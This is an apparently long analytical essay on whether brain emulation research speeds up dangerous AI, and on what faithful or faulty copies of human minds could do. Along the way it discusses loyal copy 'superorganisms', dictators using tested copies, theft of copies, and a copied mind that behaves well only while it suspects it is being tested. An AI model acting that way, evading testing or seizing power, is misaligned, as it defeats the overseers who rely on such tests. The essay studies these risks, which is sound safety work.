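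The argument begins with the many separate things a brain emulation must capture. These include the wiring, how each type of neuron fires, how chemical signals change that firing over minutes, how genes switch on and off over hours, and how neurons grow branches over days. A laboratory can make progress on any of these without the others.

The problems in brain research also vary widely in difficulty. It is easier to reach the surface of the brain than its depths, to study a common cell than a rare one, and to measure a change that takes milliseconds than one that takes a week. Unless a project has extraordinary resources, it will solve the easier problems and get stuck on the others. Benson-Tilsen rejects the idea of jumping from no emulation to a complete one, because this kind of research produces a long series of noisy and incomplete results.

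Other AI developers could use those results as they came out. They wouldn't need a program that was human, or even coherent, as long as part of it did something their own systems couldn't. In one of his examples, a team has emulated a mouse and is working toward emulating a person. Another company takes the emulated mouse's cortex, enlarges it many times over and trains it on whatever tasks it likes. The enlarged cortex wouldn't have to behave like a mouse's, so the company could skip most of the checks that slowed the original project.

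Teams trying to emulate a brain may themselves show others how to turn an incomplete brain model into a more capable program, because they will be tempted to use training to set the numbers they can't measure. Lappalainen and colleagues did this with 734 numbers in their model of the fly's visual system. Benson-Tilsen points out that such training favours whatever makes the model work, which need not be what the brain does.

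Secrecy might keep brain research from bringing dangerous AI sooner, but he doubts that anyone could maintain it. The project would last for years and need many specialists, who would take their knowledge with them when they changed jobs. Competitors could also learn where to look just from hearing that a method works. His doubts look reasonable for a project that might need over a thousand laboratory staff. A private company could perhaps guard its results better than a university, but Flourish, the best-funded private company in the area, wants the results so it can build AI.

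He also considers two ways to avoid dangerous results altogether. The first is to copy the brain while deliberately avoiding learning how it works. He thinks this would fail in practice, because nearly every proposal for making emulation affordable relies on partial models or on training. The second is to emulate only the fast electrical activity and leave out the slow chemistry behind learning. This would give AI companies little they could use, but the emulated person would last only about a minute, and he doubts that such a person would be more useful than an existing language model.

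### Which parts would be worth taking

The weakest step in this argument is probably the assumption that early results would be valuable to an AI company. By Benson-Tilsen's own account, the easy parts come first, and these are the wiring and the millisecond behaviour of neurons. AI developers already have excellent ways of making artificial neurons respond to their inputs. They might lack the brain's way of learning something new from little experience, but this depends on the update rules, which are among the hardest things to measure. A project that stalls a third of the way through may therefore have produced nothing an AI company would want to use.

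That shortens the dangerous period but doesn't eliminate it. In the memo's schedule, the team has to know the update rules before it can test a mouse properly, and it has to test the mouse before it scans a person. Even with superintelligent help, the team would therefore have the update rules, the most valuable ingredient, four to eight months before the first human emulation. Without that help, the gap would more likely be years. The memo's author thinks the leak is too small to matter, but the schedule follows the order of events that Benson-Tilsen fears.

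One objection to his essay is that AI companies are improving their systems quickly enough without help from brain research. A leak would therefore make no difference unless governments stopped the companies, and then there would be nobody to leak to. Benson-Tilsen replied that this undermines the case for emulation too. He argued that people who want an emulated human to rescue the world from AI must believe that human brains have some decisive ability that the companies' systems lack. Emulating a complete human brain would put that ability into a computer, and most of it would presumably be there some time before the emulation was complete.

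The reply works well against people who want emulations for that purpose. It doesn't apply to someone who wants them to test drugs or study memory and who thinks AI companies already know, or soon will know, everything they could learn from a brain. For that person the leak is harmless, but the research is also irrelevant to AI safety.

Critics also point out that engineers can read every connection strength and activation in a large language model and still can't extract a theory of intelligence from it, so they doubt that a complete record of a brain would reveal more. The comparison is good, and it fits what Jonas and Kording found with their microprocessor, but it shows only that a leak is unlikely to yield understanding. The company with the enlarged mouse cortex doesn't understand the cortex either, and doesn't need to as long as training improves the cortex's performance.

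There is no example of such a leak so far. Neuroscience has contributed very little to AI in recent years. Benson-Tilsen agrees, and attributes this to how little of the brain anyone has managed to emulate, but it could equally be that engineers don't need the brain's methods. No evidence yet distinguishes these explanations, so he is asking people to give up a line of research because of a transfer that nobody has seen. He says that his opinions are mostly recent and that he isn't remotely close to being an expert in neuroscience, and he acknowledges that partial emulations may be much harder to exploit than he thinks.

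Spillovers can also be good. *Digital people could make AI safer* argues that neuroscience aimed at emulation can be useful long before any emulations exist. Its example is the high-bandwidth brain-computer interface, which might help people keep AI aligned with what they want. Benson-Tilsen would accept some risk for an interface that made people more intelligent, but he doesn't see how an interface would do that. Both positions assume that an unfinished project produces useful results, but they disagree about who would use them.

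### The dispute over wiring maps

Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen that a project aiming at true human emulation would probably do harm. They disagree about connectomics, which Byrnes considers one of the best things anyone could fund.

He reasons from his division of the brain that the dangerous knowledge is how the cortex learns, and he thinks a whole-brain wiring map would add little to it. Researchers have already written tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex. They also have the MICrONS wiring map of a cubic millimetre, atlases of which genes each type of cortical cell uses, and a steady supply of small studies on circuits that recur throughout the cortex. If the cortex is uniform, mapping the rest would mostly repeat what they have, and no wiring map shows the learning rules directly.

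Byrnes describes the Steering Subsystem as a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as keeping track of loneliness. By his count, the handful of laboratories that specialise in this work characterise about ten groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map would show what each group connects to, and so which ones laboratories should study first, though it wouldn't explain what any of them does.

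He expects this to help with safety because he thinks those groups produce much of human kindness. If researchers knew how the brain produces compassion, they would know better what to build into a machine that learns as people do. AI companies would have little use for this knowledge, since on his theory a machine can be intelligent without human social drives. He therefore argues that research on what to reward a machine for won't happen by default and would barely speed up AGI.

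Benson-Tilsen gave several answers, some stronger than others. He said that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier, but admitted he knew less about this than Byrnes. His essay isn't mainly about connectomics, and he agreed that connectomics alone could never produce an emulation.

He relies more on the track record of similar proposals. Many people have offered work that they said would speed up AI a little and make it much safer. He thinks the results have been bad and that funders couldn't tell in advance that they would be. He compares the situation to a used-car lot that may have a good car on it, but where a buyer who can't tell which one it is should shop elsewhere. Byrnes thinks this is an overreaction. He says that speeding up AI should count heavily against a proposal but not automatically rule it out, so somebody still has to examine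 each one.

One of Benson-Tilsen's answers is that the research may be safe because it avoids the hard problem of how intelligence works. He thinks researchers can't know what a very intelligent mind will end up doing unless they understand what happens to its values as it learns and changes itself, and that they can't study this without studying intelligence. Research that avoids intelligence would therefore be harmless but mostly useless. Byrnes thinks this standard is too strict. He argues that parents leave the world to their children without proof of how the children's values will develop, and that a machine with a good disposition might be enough. Benson-Tilsen replied that children, unlike machines, start out with human values because they are human.

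Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes disagree partly because they expect AGI at different times. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI is more likely than not to take over 20 years, a view he says almost no one else holds. If he is right, brain research could bring AGI forward by many years. Byrnes thinks AGI will probably take less than 20 years, though he is far from ruling out longer. He imagines a basic human connectome in about 2040, or 2050 or later if money is short, and wants work to begin now because it can't be rushed. If the fastest AI forecasts are right, AGI will arrive before the connectome could help or the leak Benson-Tilsen fears could do harm.

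The evidence so far supports Byrnes's argument about data. The data from the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is public, and nobody has reported using it to find a better learning algorithm. But Flourish's plan to study cortical columns suggests that at least one well-funded group expects more wiring data to help it find the algorithm. Byrnes's case is also weaker for tools than for data, because a method that makes it cheap to map the hypothalamus also makes it cheap to map cortex, and its developer can't choose who uses it next.

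### A day for every $100 million

The memo's author tried to put a number on the leak. An appendix estimates how much sooner AGI would arrive if somebody spent $100 million on emulation research beforehand. The formula is

acceleration in years = F × (I ÷ N)

where F is the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience, I is the investment, and N is the world's yearly spending on the kind of neuroscience that could help AI. The central estimate takes F as 3% and I ÷ N as 7%:

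0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, or about 0.8 days

The number of years until AGI doesn't appear in the formula because two effects cancel. Over a longer wait, neuroscience contributes more in total, but $100 million is a smaller share of the spending on it.

The 3% estimate is based on a list of 20 major advances in AI since 1958. In the appendix, the author credits neuroscience with a strong influence on two of them, the idea of a neural network and the convolutional network, and a weak influence on five more. The author finds no influence on the other 13, which include backpropagation and the transformer. The author then estimates that neuroscience accounts for 20% of progress on a generous reading of the whole history, about 5% over the past 15 years, and close to nothing over the past five. The author thinks the most likely value is zero, and the average is 3% only because larger values are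 possible.

A comparison of budgets supports the low figure. AI companies spend $100–200 billion a year on research and development, while relevant neuroscience gets a few billion. If neuroscience contributed much more than its share of the funding, the companies would be making a huge mistake by not funding it. This argument is weaker than it sounds because companies can't easily keep the benefits of basic science to themselves, which is a standard reason for businesses to underfund it.

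The 7% figure is even less reliable. It implies that relevant neuroscience gets about $1.4 billion a year, which fits the appendix's range of $1–2 billion, but elsewhere the appendix gives $2–4 billion. At $3 billion, the acceleration falls to under half a day. These uncertainties matter little to someone deciding whether to spend $100 million, because the estimated acceleration is tiny in every version.

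Flourish and Astera have announced commitments totaling about $2.1 billion, if Astera's two pledges are separate. That is 21 times the investment in the appendix, so the last column shows the estimates multiplied by 21.

| Estimate | Share of AI progress (F) | Share of neuroscience (I ÷ N) | Effect of $100 million | Scaled to $2.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 5% | 0.2 days | 4 days |
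| Central | 3% | 7% | 0.8 days | 16 days |
| High | 10% | 10% | 4 days | 11 weeks |

The author rounds the central result to about a day, which would make the scaled figure three weeks. If Astera's larger pledge includes the smaller one, the scaled figure drops to about two weeks. Three weeks would matter somewhat to someone who thinks AGI will probably kill everybody, but forecasters disagree by far more than that about when AGI will arrive.

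### Why the average may mislead

Multiplying by 21 assumes that each dollar buys a small, steady amount of progress, which suits a field that improves existing methods slightly every year. But Flourish and Astera are looking for the brain's own way of producing intelligence. The $2.1 billion may not speed up AI at all if they don't find it. If they do, the effect depends on how good the discovery is and hardly at all on what it cost.

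The appendix contains a rough version of this case. It supposes a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea that brings AGI forward by five years. That averages one year per decade, so F rises to 10%, which the author considers generous. At $1.4 billion a year, relevant neuroscience costs $14 billion over the decade, and $2.1 billion is 15% of that. Giving the two organisations 15% of the chance means multiplying it by 20%:

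0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03

They would then have a 3% chance of bringing AGI five years sooner, in which case the world would lose five years of preparation, and a 97% chance of having no effect on when it arrives. The average speedup is about eight weeks, but a speedup of that size is unlikely. By the same calculation, a $100 million project would have about a 1 in 700 chance of bringing AGI five years sooner.

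Even 3% may be too low, because it assumes the two organisations are typical of neuroscience. Most laboratories are studying something else, while these two are deliberately looking for the algorithm and have people who can turn it into software. The figure may also be too high, since Jonas and Kording's results suggest that money and data are not enough to find the algorithm. I ÷ N can't show which is the case, because it measures a laboratory's budget and not whether its idea is right.

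A conventional emulation project aims mainly to scan and reproduce brains, so it would probably have a smaller chance per dollar of finding the algorithm than a project searching for it. Benson-Tilsen worries that it might supply the missing measurements to a group that is searching. The spending would then advance AI more than its share of the neuroscience budget implies, though nobody has estimated how much more.

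How much a discovery could speed up AGI also depends on how far away AGI already is. A discovery can't bring AGI forward by five years if AGI is only two years away, and any new learning method would take time to develop before it could outdo systems built with hundreds of billions of dollars. On AI Futures' trend, a brain algorithm discovered in 2030 may change very little. On the Forecasting Research Institute's dates, the same discovery would come 17 to 20 years before AGI was due and could matter a great deal. People who expect AGI soon therefore have much less reason to fear brain research in particular than people who think today's methods will stall.

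A ban on large AI projects would also change the estimate. The 3% figure for neuroscience's share of progress assumes that companies spend over $100 billion a year on everything else. If governments stopped most of that spending, the remaining progress would come from work that is hard to police, including small experiments and theory, and brain research could make up a large part of it. At a share of 50%, $100 million would bring AGI forward by about 13 days instead of less than one, though AGI would arrive much later under a ban. Benson-Tilsen is especially worried about this case, because research that looks like neuroscience could gradually weaken a pause that everyone thought was working.

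The memo's author thinks emulations could matter to the arrival of AGI only under such a pause, because otherwise they would come too late and cost too much. The author gives about a 1% chance that the world both pauses and has a real use for them. A leak from emulation research would do the most damage in the one scenario where the research might do some good.

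## What a faithful copy of a human mind could do

Suppose a team produces a program that thinks, remembers and decides as one particular person did. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014), Bostrom wrote that a good enough copy would keep the person's beliefs, desires and personality, though he expected cruder, distorted copies to come first. The perfect copy deserves separate consideration because any danger it poses comes from what people can do with a mind once it is software.

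A single copy running at normal speed would be one more, rather helpless person. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives two reasons why copies might become very powerful: faster hardware could let them think faster than people, and it might be possible to duplicate them repeatedly. Because a copy would be software, people could also edit it, steal it, and restore it from a backup.

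### Thinking faster than a person

A copy running a thousand times faster than its original would live through nearly three years every day, so it could do that much planning in the time a rival government took to respond if the response took one day.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that early copies are unlikely to come anywhere near this, and puts the limit at about five times human speed. The program simulates the brain in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, so at five times human speed the computer has 20 microseconds (millionths of a second) to finish each step. If 20,000 chips share the brain's 86 billion neurons, each chip holds about 4.3 million, and updating them takes roughly 11 microseconds. The remaining 9 microseconds have to cover the spikes and the messages between chips. At ten times human speed, the computer would have only 10 microseconds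 per step, which isn't enough to update the neurons.

Adding chips would speed up the updates, but messages would still take time to cross the network. At a hundred times human speed, each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a single message takes to get there and back. This is a limit of today's hardware, and better chips designed for the purpose might raise it.

### Nine copies or nine hundred

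Making the first copy of a person takes a factory full of microscopes. Making the second takes a duplicate of the file and another 20,000 chips, so the supply of chips limits how many copies can run at once. The memo's author took figures for the world's stock of AI chips from the *AI 2027* forecast, which converts them all into H100-equivalents. For the end of 2025 the sum is

18,000,000 ÷ 20,000 = 900

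| End of year | H100-equivalents | Copies using all of them | Copies using 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 900 | 9 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 2,000 | 20 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 5,000 | 50 |

Nobody would use all the world's AI computing to run copied minds, and the author considers even 1% generous. Nine copies running at five times human speed for all 168 hours of the week would do the work of about 190 people on 40-hour weeks. Nine hundred copies would do the work of about 19,000 people, roughly the staff of one large company.

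They would also be very expensive workers. At $40,000 an hour, one copy would cost about $350 million a year. Even at full speed, an hour of its work would cost $8,000, which is 40 times the $200 the author assumes for a senior professional. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 instances of a leading AI model, or about 200 if future models need 100 chips each.

Early copies would therefore probably belong to governments or very rich companies, and would add little to the labour those owners could already get from people and AI. Any great influence they had would come from the jobs people gave them. For example, nine copies of a general could matter a lot if people put them in command of an army.

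These figures depend most on when copying becomes possible. The table stops at 2027, but Schons's optimistic date for emulating a human is the late 2040s. If the stock of chips had grown a thousandfold from its 2025 level by then, 1% of those chips would run 9,000 copies. The small numbers hold only if AGI arrives very soon and helps a team copy somebody within a year or so.

The number of chips per copy could also change. At the ends of the memo's range, 10,000 and 40,000, every figure in the table would double or halve. Distillation, in which engineers train a smaller network to imitate the full emulation, might reduce the number far more. The researcher Joe Carlsmith estimated in 2020 that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to do what a brain does. Only about 15 H100s would be needed for that at the speed they reach on brain models, so the chips of 2025 could run 1.2 million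 such minds if memory were not a limit. The memo's author thinks engineers could probably distil a person's next few seconds of behaviour, but is much less confident that they could distil how someone's memories and beliefs develop over years. A distilled mind might also be a simulation of the person rather than a faithful copy.

### Groups of copies with one purpose

Copies of one person might cooperate in ways that unrelated people can't. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

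The sacrifice would usually be deletion. An owner could save a worker's state when she is rested and interested in the job. Whenever a short task came up, the owner would start a copy from that file, let her finish, and delete her to free the chips for the next copy, so every task would get a rested worker. Shulman thought this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. Most people in the copy's position would rather escape, but a member of a superorganism would let another copy take her place.

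An owner could also use saved files to guarantee the copies' loyalty. The owner would test one copy exhaustively, by staging situations and inspecting its software directly, and then make as many more from the same file as the job needs. Each copy would work for a short time, and the owner would delete it before its experiences could change its values.

Shulman thought some people would accept this. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. The survey didn't cover the situation members of a superorganism would face, where one copy is deleted while another lives on. Someone who thinks deletion is death might still accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

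He expected competing companies to keep making copies until a copy's wage fell to the cost of renting its hardware. At that point, even a slightly more productive group could outbid everyone else for chips, and people who refused deletion could not afford to exist. Countries that banned the practice would fall behind those that allowed it.

At the memo's prices, this competition would never start. A copy's work would have to become about 40 times cheaper to match the price of a human professional's, and using copies only when they are freshest would close only part of that gap. Copies would also have to compete with AI for the same chips. Shulman wrote before any of today's AI systems existed, and he assumed that emulations would be the cheapest workers.

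His political argument works with fewer copies. He imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other with a first strike but certain to lose 90% of its own population in return. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death, which gives them a strong reason not to attack. A superorganism would see the loss as routine deletion and would quickly replace its members on new hardware built with captured resources.

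Copies of one loyal person's mind could also staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force. A dictator normally depends on people who may refuse an order, but copies made from a tested file wouldn't refuse. Shulman suggested that a copy might be assigned to watch each of the other residents, which could protect a liberal constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state. Watching a town of 100,000 this way would take 2 billion chips, over a hundred times the 2025 stock. But a dictator might need only a few dozen copies, in the posts where a refusal would matter most.

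The same methods could help countries keep treaties. Two governments that distrust each other could send joint inspection teams that include copies loyal to each side. If the teams could send only short, public messages and were regularly reset to their saved states, neither government would have to fear that the teams were collecting secrets.

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson describes the paper as an auxiliary argument for the view that a single powerful mind will soon rule the world. Shulman did think superorganisms would make a single world authority easier to create. He thought such an authority might impose terrible values, but might also prevent the kind of outcome Bostrom explored in *The Future of Human Evolution*, in which competition among uploaded minds gradually eliminates happiness, humour and perhaps consciousness. Shulman advised choosing and testing the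 first emulations carefully, so that any groups that grew out of them would have decent values.

### Choosing a person and changing them

If an owner can copy one person's mind many times, that person's character matters a great deal. This is why Yampolskiy counted uploading an unvetted human as a design mistake. A greedy or envious person usually does limited damage because others can resist, but an uploaded one might have enough power to overcome them. He made the same argument about people who use computers to amplify their own intelligence.

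Vetting people before the scan would help, but an interview can't show how someone will behave with many copies and no body. Tests on the copy could show more, because the testers could restore the same file repeatedly and offer it power under many different circumstances. But a copy of a clever person might guess that it was being tested and behave well until the test was over.

The testers would also have to agree on what they were looking for, because a candidate who passed one country's vetting could seem dangerous to another country. Yampolskiy points out that people in the West would consider an AI malevolent if the Islamic State had built it to enforce religious law, and that the Islamic State would feel the same about an AI that enforced liberal democracy.

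The copied person might also change. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", tangled software that nobody designed for easy improvement. But an emulation is software, so experimenters could modify it by trial and error. Shulman described changing an emulation to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or different genes. Most changes would leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, so the experimenters would delete those copies and duplicate any that improved.

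Self-modification is probably the most dangerous of these abilities in the long run, because it removes the reason for trusting a copy. Salamon warns that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. According to the memo, small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, and making someone much more intelligent is a far bigger change. Early on, though, a shortage of chips would limit experiments. Shulman imagined trials on thousands or millions of copies, and running even 1,000 at once would take 20 million chips, more than the world had at the end of 2025.

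### Theft, tampering and open research

Even a well-chosen person might not remain in charge of their own copy. Yampolskiy notes that anyone with access to an AI project, even a janitor, could sabotage it, and that an outsider could blackmail a system that cares deeply about someone. A copy could be vulnerable to such blackmail if the original person has children. Gizmodo warns that if the law doesn't recognise the copy as a person, its owner may be free to edit it destructively.

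Stealing an early copy would be difficult. The file would be about 3.5 petabytes and would take more than a month to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. The thief would then need thousands of chips close together to run it, because messages between hacked home computers would be far too slow. It would be easier to bribe an employee or take control of the data centre where the copy already runs. Any advance that let a copy run on fewer chips would also make theft easier.

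In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked whether emulation has predictable features that could make it catastrophic, and whether governments could do anything about them. They concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which the research happens.

They thought emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. Going by the chip counts, the same emulation technology could support 900 copies at the end of 2025 and 5,000 two years later. Hardware has improved enormously since 2014, so some of the safety they hoped an early arrival would bring has already been lost.

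They also thought it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. Presumably a larger starting population makes it harder for one person's copies to dominate. They called this prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. Scanning first also looks hard to do, since a team needs to know how neurons change with experience before it can make a copy that learns.

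They thought emulation would be comparatively safe if security lets owners enforce their rights to processing time, but expected it to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal. Stealing processing time would let a copy multiply without being limited by what it or its owner can afford.

They also thought open research would make emulation safer if people can keep the computers that run it secure, but possibly more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. When computers are secure, publishing the methods lets many groups check the software and run their own copies, so no single owner gets a monopoly. But if computers are insecure, publication gives thieves a working program that they can run on stolen computing power.

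Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommended open scientific methods and open-source software, citing some arguments that computers can be made secure enough. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in 2026 make that recommendation look less safe. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws, so it is still unclear whether attackers or defenders will win.

Making the software open would also help competition less than it appears to, at least at first, because free software is of little use to anyone who can't spend $350 million a year running it.

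If AI arrives before emulation, it could also threaten emulated humans. *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum about Eckersley and Sandberg's paper, argues that a highly capable AI could probably hack or enslave an emulated human fairly easily. It is only a forum post, but the worry is reasonable.

### The case for copying people first

Someone can accept all of this and still believe that a copied human is the safest powerful mind anyone could make. Developers of other AI have to give it suitable motives, and they may fail without realising it. A copied person starts with human motives, including whatever conscience and affection the original had. People also have a lifetime of practice at judging other people's abilities and honesty, and laws and institutions for restraining people already exist. In *Why Whole Brain Emulation isn't a threat to humanity*,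 written for the Carboncopies Foundation, Wong (2024) expects emulation to produce a "controllable and safe, fully digitized consciousness".

Salamon is more cautious. She thinks emulation can't be a stable stopping point, because copied researchers could design AGI faster than ordinary ones, but that it would probably improve humanity's chances. Since the copies would be more or less human, people could prepare safety measures for them in advance. If one country led an arms race by four years, as she says the United States did with the nuclear bomb, and its copies ran a thousand times faster than people, it would have 4,000 years of thinking time to work on safety.

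She had other reasons for hope. People who might live forever could be more careful about the future. They would also speed up along with their computers, so the AI programs they experimented with wouldn't seem to get faster and would be easier to keep track of.

Much of what a copy could do depends on its speed. At five times human speed, a handful of copies would each get 20 years of thinking time from a four-year lead. Twenty years of work by nine excellent researchers would be valuable, but a government could get more, for much less money, by hiring 200 researchers for the same four years.

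Copies might still be useful for managing other AI, if the job needs someone with human values and AI can't yet do it reliably. The memo questions whether a copy would be more trustworthy than AI, because developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model and will have tested it far more. The first reason is debatable, since a computer stores an emulation's state just as completely, although people have no practice reading one. It is harder to answer the memo's other objection, that even a perfect copy would live in circumstances no human has experienced, so the original's good character may be a poor guide to how the copy would behave.

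Researchers could instead study a copy as a working example of human values and use what they learned to design other AI. The author replies that language models have already learned much about those values from human writing, and that researchers can interview people, which doesn't require killing them. But knowing what people value doesn't make a machine care about it. Researchers might learn how caring works from a copy, though they might learn it from the brain's reward circuits well before anyone finished an emulation.

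Many of the precautions that would make copies safer would be terrible to inflict on a person. Testers would deceive copies with staged situations, erase their memories and delete them. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that the dangers of unsafe AI and of mistreating AI interact, which would make it very hard to avoid both with systems that deserve moral consideration. A faithful copy of a person has about as good a claim to that consideration as any program could. Salamon accepts that moral objections might rule out some of the controls she describes, and a team that respected those objections would know less about the people it had copied.

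### Two transitions instead of one

Bostrom doubted each of the main arguments for emulation in his book *Superintelligence*, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary. People understand ordinary humans but have much less idea how modified ones would behave, and designers can deliberately make an AI easy to understand. Keeping someone's values might require a more exact copy than doing useful work would. Human nature also may not be a good model to copy. Emulation might bring a slower transition, which would be easier to control, but he thought this would also make competition among many powers more likely, which he considered bad.

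He also pointed out that emulation wouldn't replace AGI. If copies came first, somebody would probably build AGI later, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions. If the first has a chance *a* of ending in catastrophe and the second has a chance *b*, the total risk is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AGI carries a 20% risk and that the transition to emulation carries a 10% risk. Developing emulation first would then be safer overall only if it nearly halved the risk of the later transition to AGI, to less than about 11%.

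Bostrom thought the second transition might indeed be milder. New AI would have less of an advantage in a world that already contained many fast minds, and an AI is probably easier to control when it isn't much more capable than its controllers. The group that led in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without having to race. He concluded that emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition, but that its overall effect is unclear once the second is included. Reducing AI's advantage would require a large population of copies, and nine copies running at five times human speed would hardly reduce it.

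If AGI arrives first, emulation can make that transition safer only if governments pause AI development and the copies arrive before the pause collapses. If the pause has a steady chance *h* of collapsing each month and the copies take *T* months to make, finishing Δ months sooner raises the chance that they arrive in time by about

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

The memo's author takes *T* as 12 months and estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would save 0.3 months. The benefit peaks at only about 0.9%, when *h* is 1 in 12. If the pause is very stable, the copies will arrive in time anyway, and if it is very fragile, they will be too late either way. Spending more wouldn't help much, because the author expects AI to redo most of the earlier research faster and better.

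## What a faulty or incomplete brain copy could do

The case for copying people assumes a good copy, but a team's first copies would probably be bad. A bad copy could cause a catastrophe only under the same five conditions that apply to any bug, one of which is that the system stays competent despite its fault.

Most software bugs don't leave a working system, because one wrong character can stop a program. Brains tolerate more damage, and people who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak. A copy would presumably inherit some of this tolerance, so a fault in a brain model is more likely than a fault in ordinary software to leave something that works.

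### Five kinds of error

Nobody has a human brain model to test, so the entries below are judgements about what each error would do.

| Error | More likely effect | When people would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing mistakes | Disabled if there are many; able but changed if they cluster in one system | At once, or only in certain situations |
| Missing molecular data | Disabled if fast signals are wrong; able but changed if slow ones are | Seconds to days |
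| Wrong update rules | Able but changed at first, then possibly disabled | Weeks or months |
| Gaps filled by machine learning | Able but changed | Late, if the training resembled the tests |
| Absent innate drives | Able but changed | When good behaviour stops paying |

A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, or 2,000 per neuron. If tracing software attached 1% of them to the wrong cells at random, each neuron would have about 20 wrong inputs. Nobody knows how many wrong inputs a mind could tolerate, but there's no reason to expect random mistakes to add up to a new goal. Enough of them would stop the copy from working, as happened with the shuffled fly brain, which couldn't pass a signal from sugar to the mouth.

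Mistakes concentrated in one system or region are more worrying than scattered ones. Thin fibres are the hardest to trace, and many of the fibres that carry dopamine and serotonin are thin and widely branched. Software that kept losing them would damage the copy's systems for reward and mood while leaving much of the rest intact. Poor images of one region would also cause concentrated damage, and the team couldn't rescan the brain because it would have been destroyed.

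Missing chemistry can cause faults that are obvious or hard to notice. If a model treats synapses that inhibit the next neuron as ones that excite it, activity could spread like a seizure, and the team would see this immediately. If the model leaves out a hormone, the copy might converse normally, but in a mood the original never had.

A single faulty copy running at human speed could do little more harm than one disturbed person, unless its owner gave it authority or made many more copies from the same file, which would all share the fault. The owner could stop a copy that went wrong and restart it from an earlier file. But this only helps with faults that develop after the scan, because a fault in the scan itself is in every file.

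### What brain injuries show

Many brain injuries take an ability away. *Loss of recent memory after bilateral hippocampal lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) describes two patients who had a severe loss of recent memory after surgeons removed the inner parts of both temporal lobes. These patients are probably the nearest human equivalent to a brain model whose synapses cannot change.

Loss of ability is also common in people with a meningioma, a tumour of the membranes around the brain. In *Preoperative executive functioning impairments in patients with a meningioma*, 353 patients took cognitive tests before surgery. On average they did worse than healthy people on almost all the tests, whether or not the tumour was near the frontal lobes.

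The patient known as EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985, had a very different result. He was an accountant and community leader, married with two children. Surgeons removed a large meningioma from above his eye sockets, and he was left with damage to the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, his intelligence and memory were above average after the damage, and he did very well on many neuropsychological tests. But he drifted through several jobs and divorced twice in two years.

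He had become terrible at making decisions. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, quote the 1985 report on how he chose a restaurant. He would discuss each one's seating plan, menu and management for hours, drive to each to see how busy it was, and still be unable to decide. He also ignored warnings from his family and friends and put all his savings into a business with a former co-worker whom their company had fired, and he went bankrupt.

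A brain copy with EVR's damage could pass an intelligence test, so a team that used only such tests might declare the copy a success. EVR's family and colleagues would have been better judges of his impairment, because it showed in his behavior over months.

EVR is one dramatic case, and later studies of groups with similar damage are less clear-cut. In one well-known test, patients choose cards from four decks. Two decks give small wins and smaller losses, and the other two give big wins and even bigger losses. According to *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia*, patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, kept choosing the bad decks after repeated losses. They also chose badly in a version where the penalties came first and the rewards later, which suggests that they were insensitive to future consequences and not just drawn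 to quick rewards.

But Messimeris and colleagues point out that people with damage to other parts of the brain can do badly on this test too. In other experiments, the patients consistently had trouble updating what they had learned when rewards changed. Results on patience and risk were mixed, and any inconsistencies in the patients' preferences were usually small.

It is also unclear whether such patients stop caring about others. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other player refuses. In *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, healthy people gave more to a man who was suffering than to a man who wasn't. The patients gave both men about the same, and so kept more money for themselves. Yet when they receive an unfair offer, they are more likely than other people to refuse it, even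 though refusing costs them money. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple change in emotional response can't explain both these refusals and the patients' readiness to sacrifice one person to save several in moral puzzles.

In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026), Scheffer, Reber and colleagues expected 13 patients with this damage to avoid empathy. In 40 trials with pictures of child refugees, each patient picked a deck of cards to choose between describing how the child looked and thinking about what the child felt. The patients chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 37% for healthy people and 44% for people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The results don't support the idea that the damage makes people unwilling to empathise, but the study was too small to detect subtle differences, and choosing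 a deck of cards isn't the same as looking after someone.

None of this damage made the patients more intelligent. Their closest thing to a gain was the extra money they kept in the ultimatum game by giving less away. An injured person still has one body, a family and one vote, while a faulty copy could run in many places at once. Brain injuries are therefore good evidence that measured intelligence can survive a large change in conduct, but a poor guide to what an altered mind would do with unusual power.

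### Damage before learning

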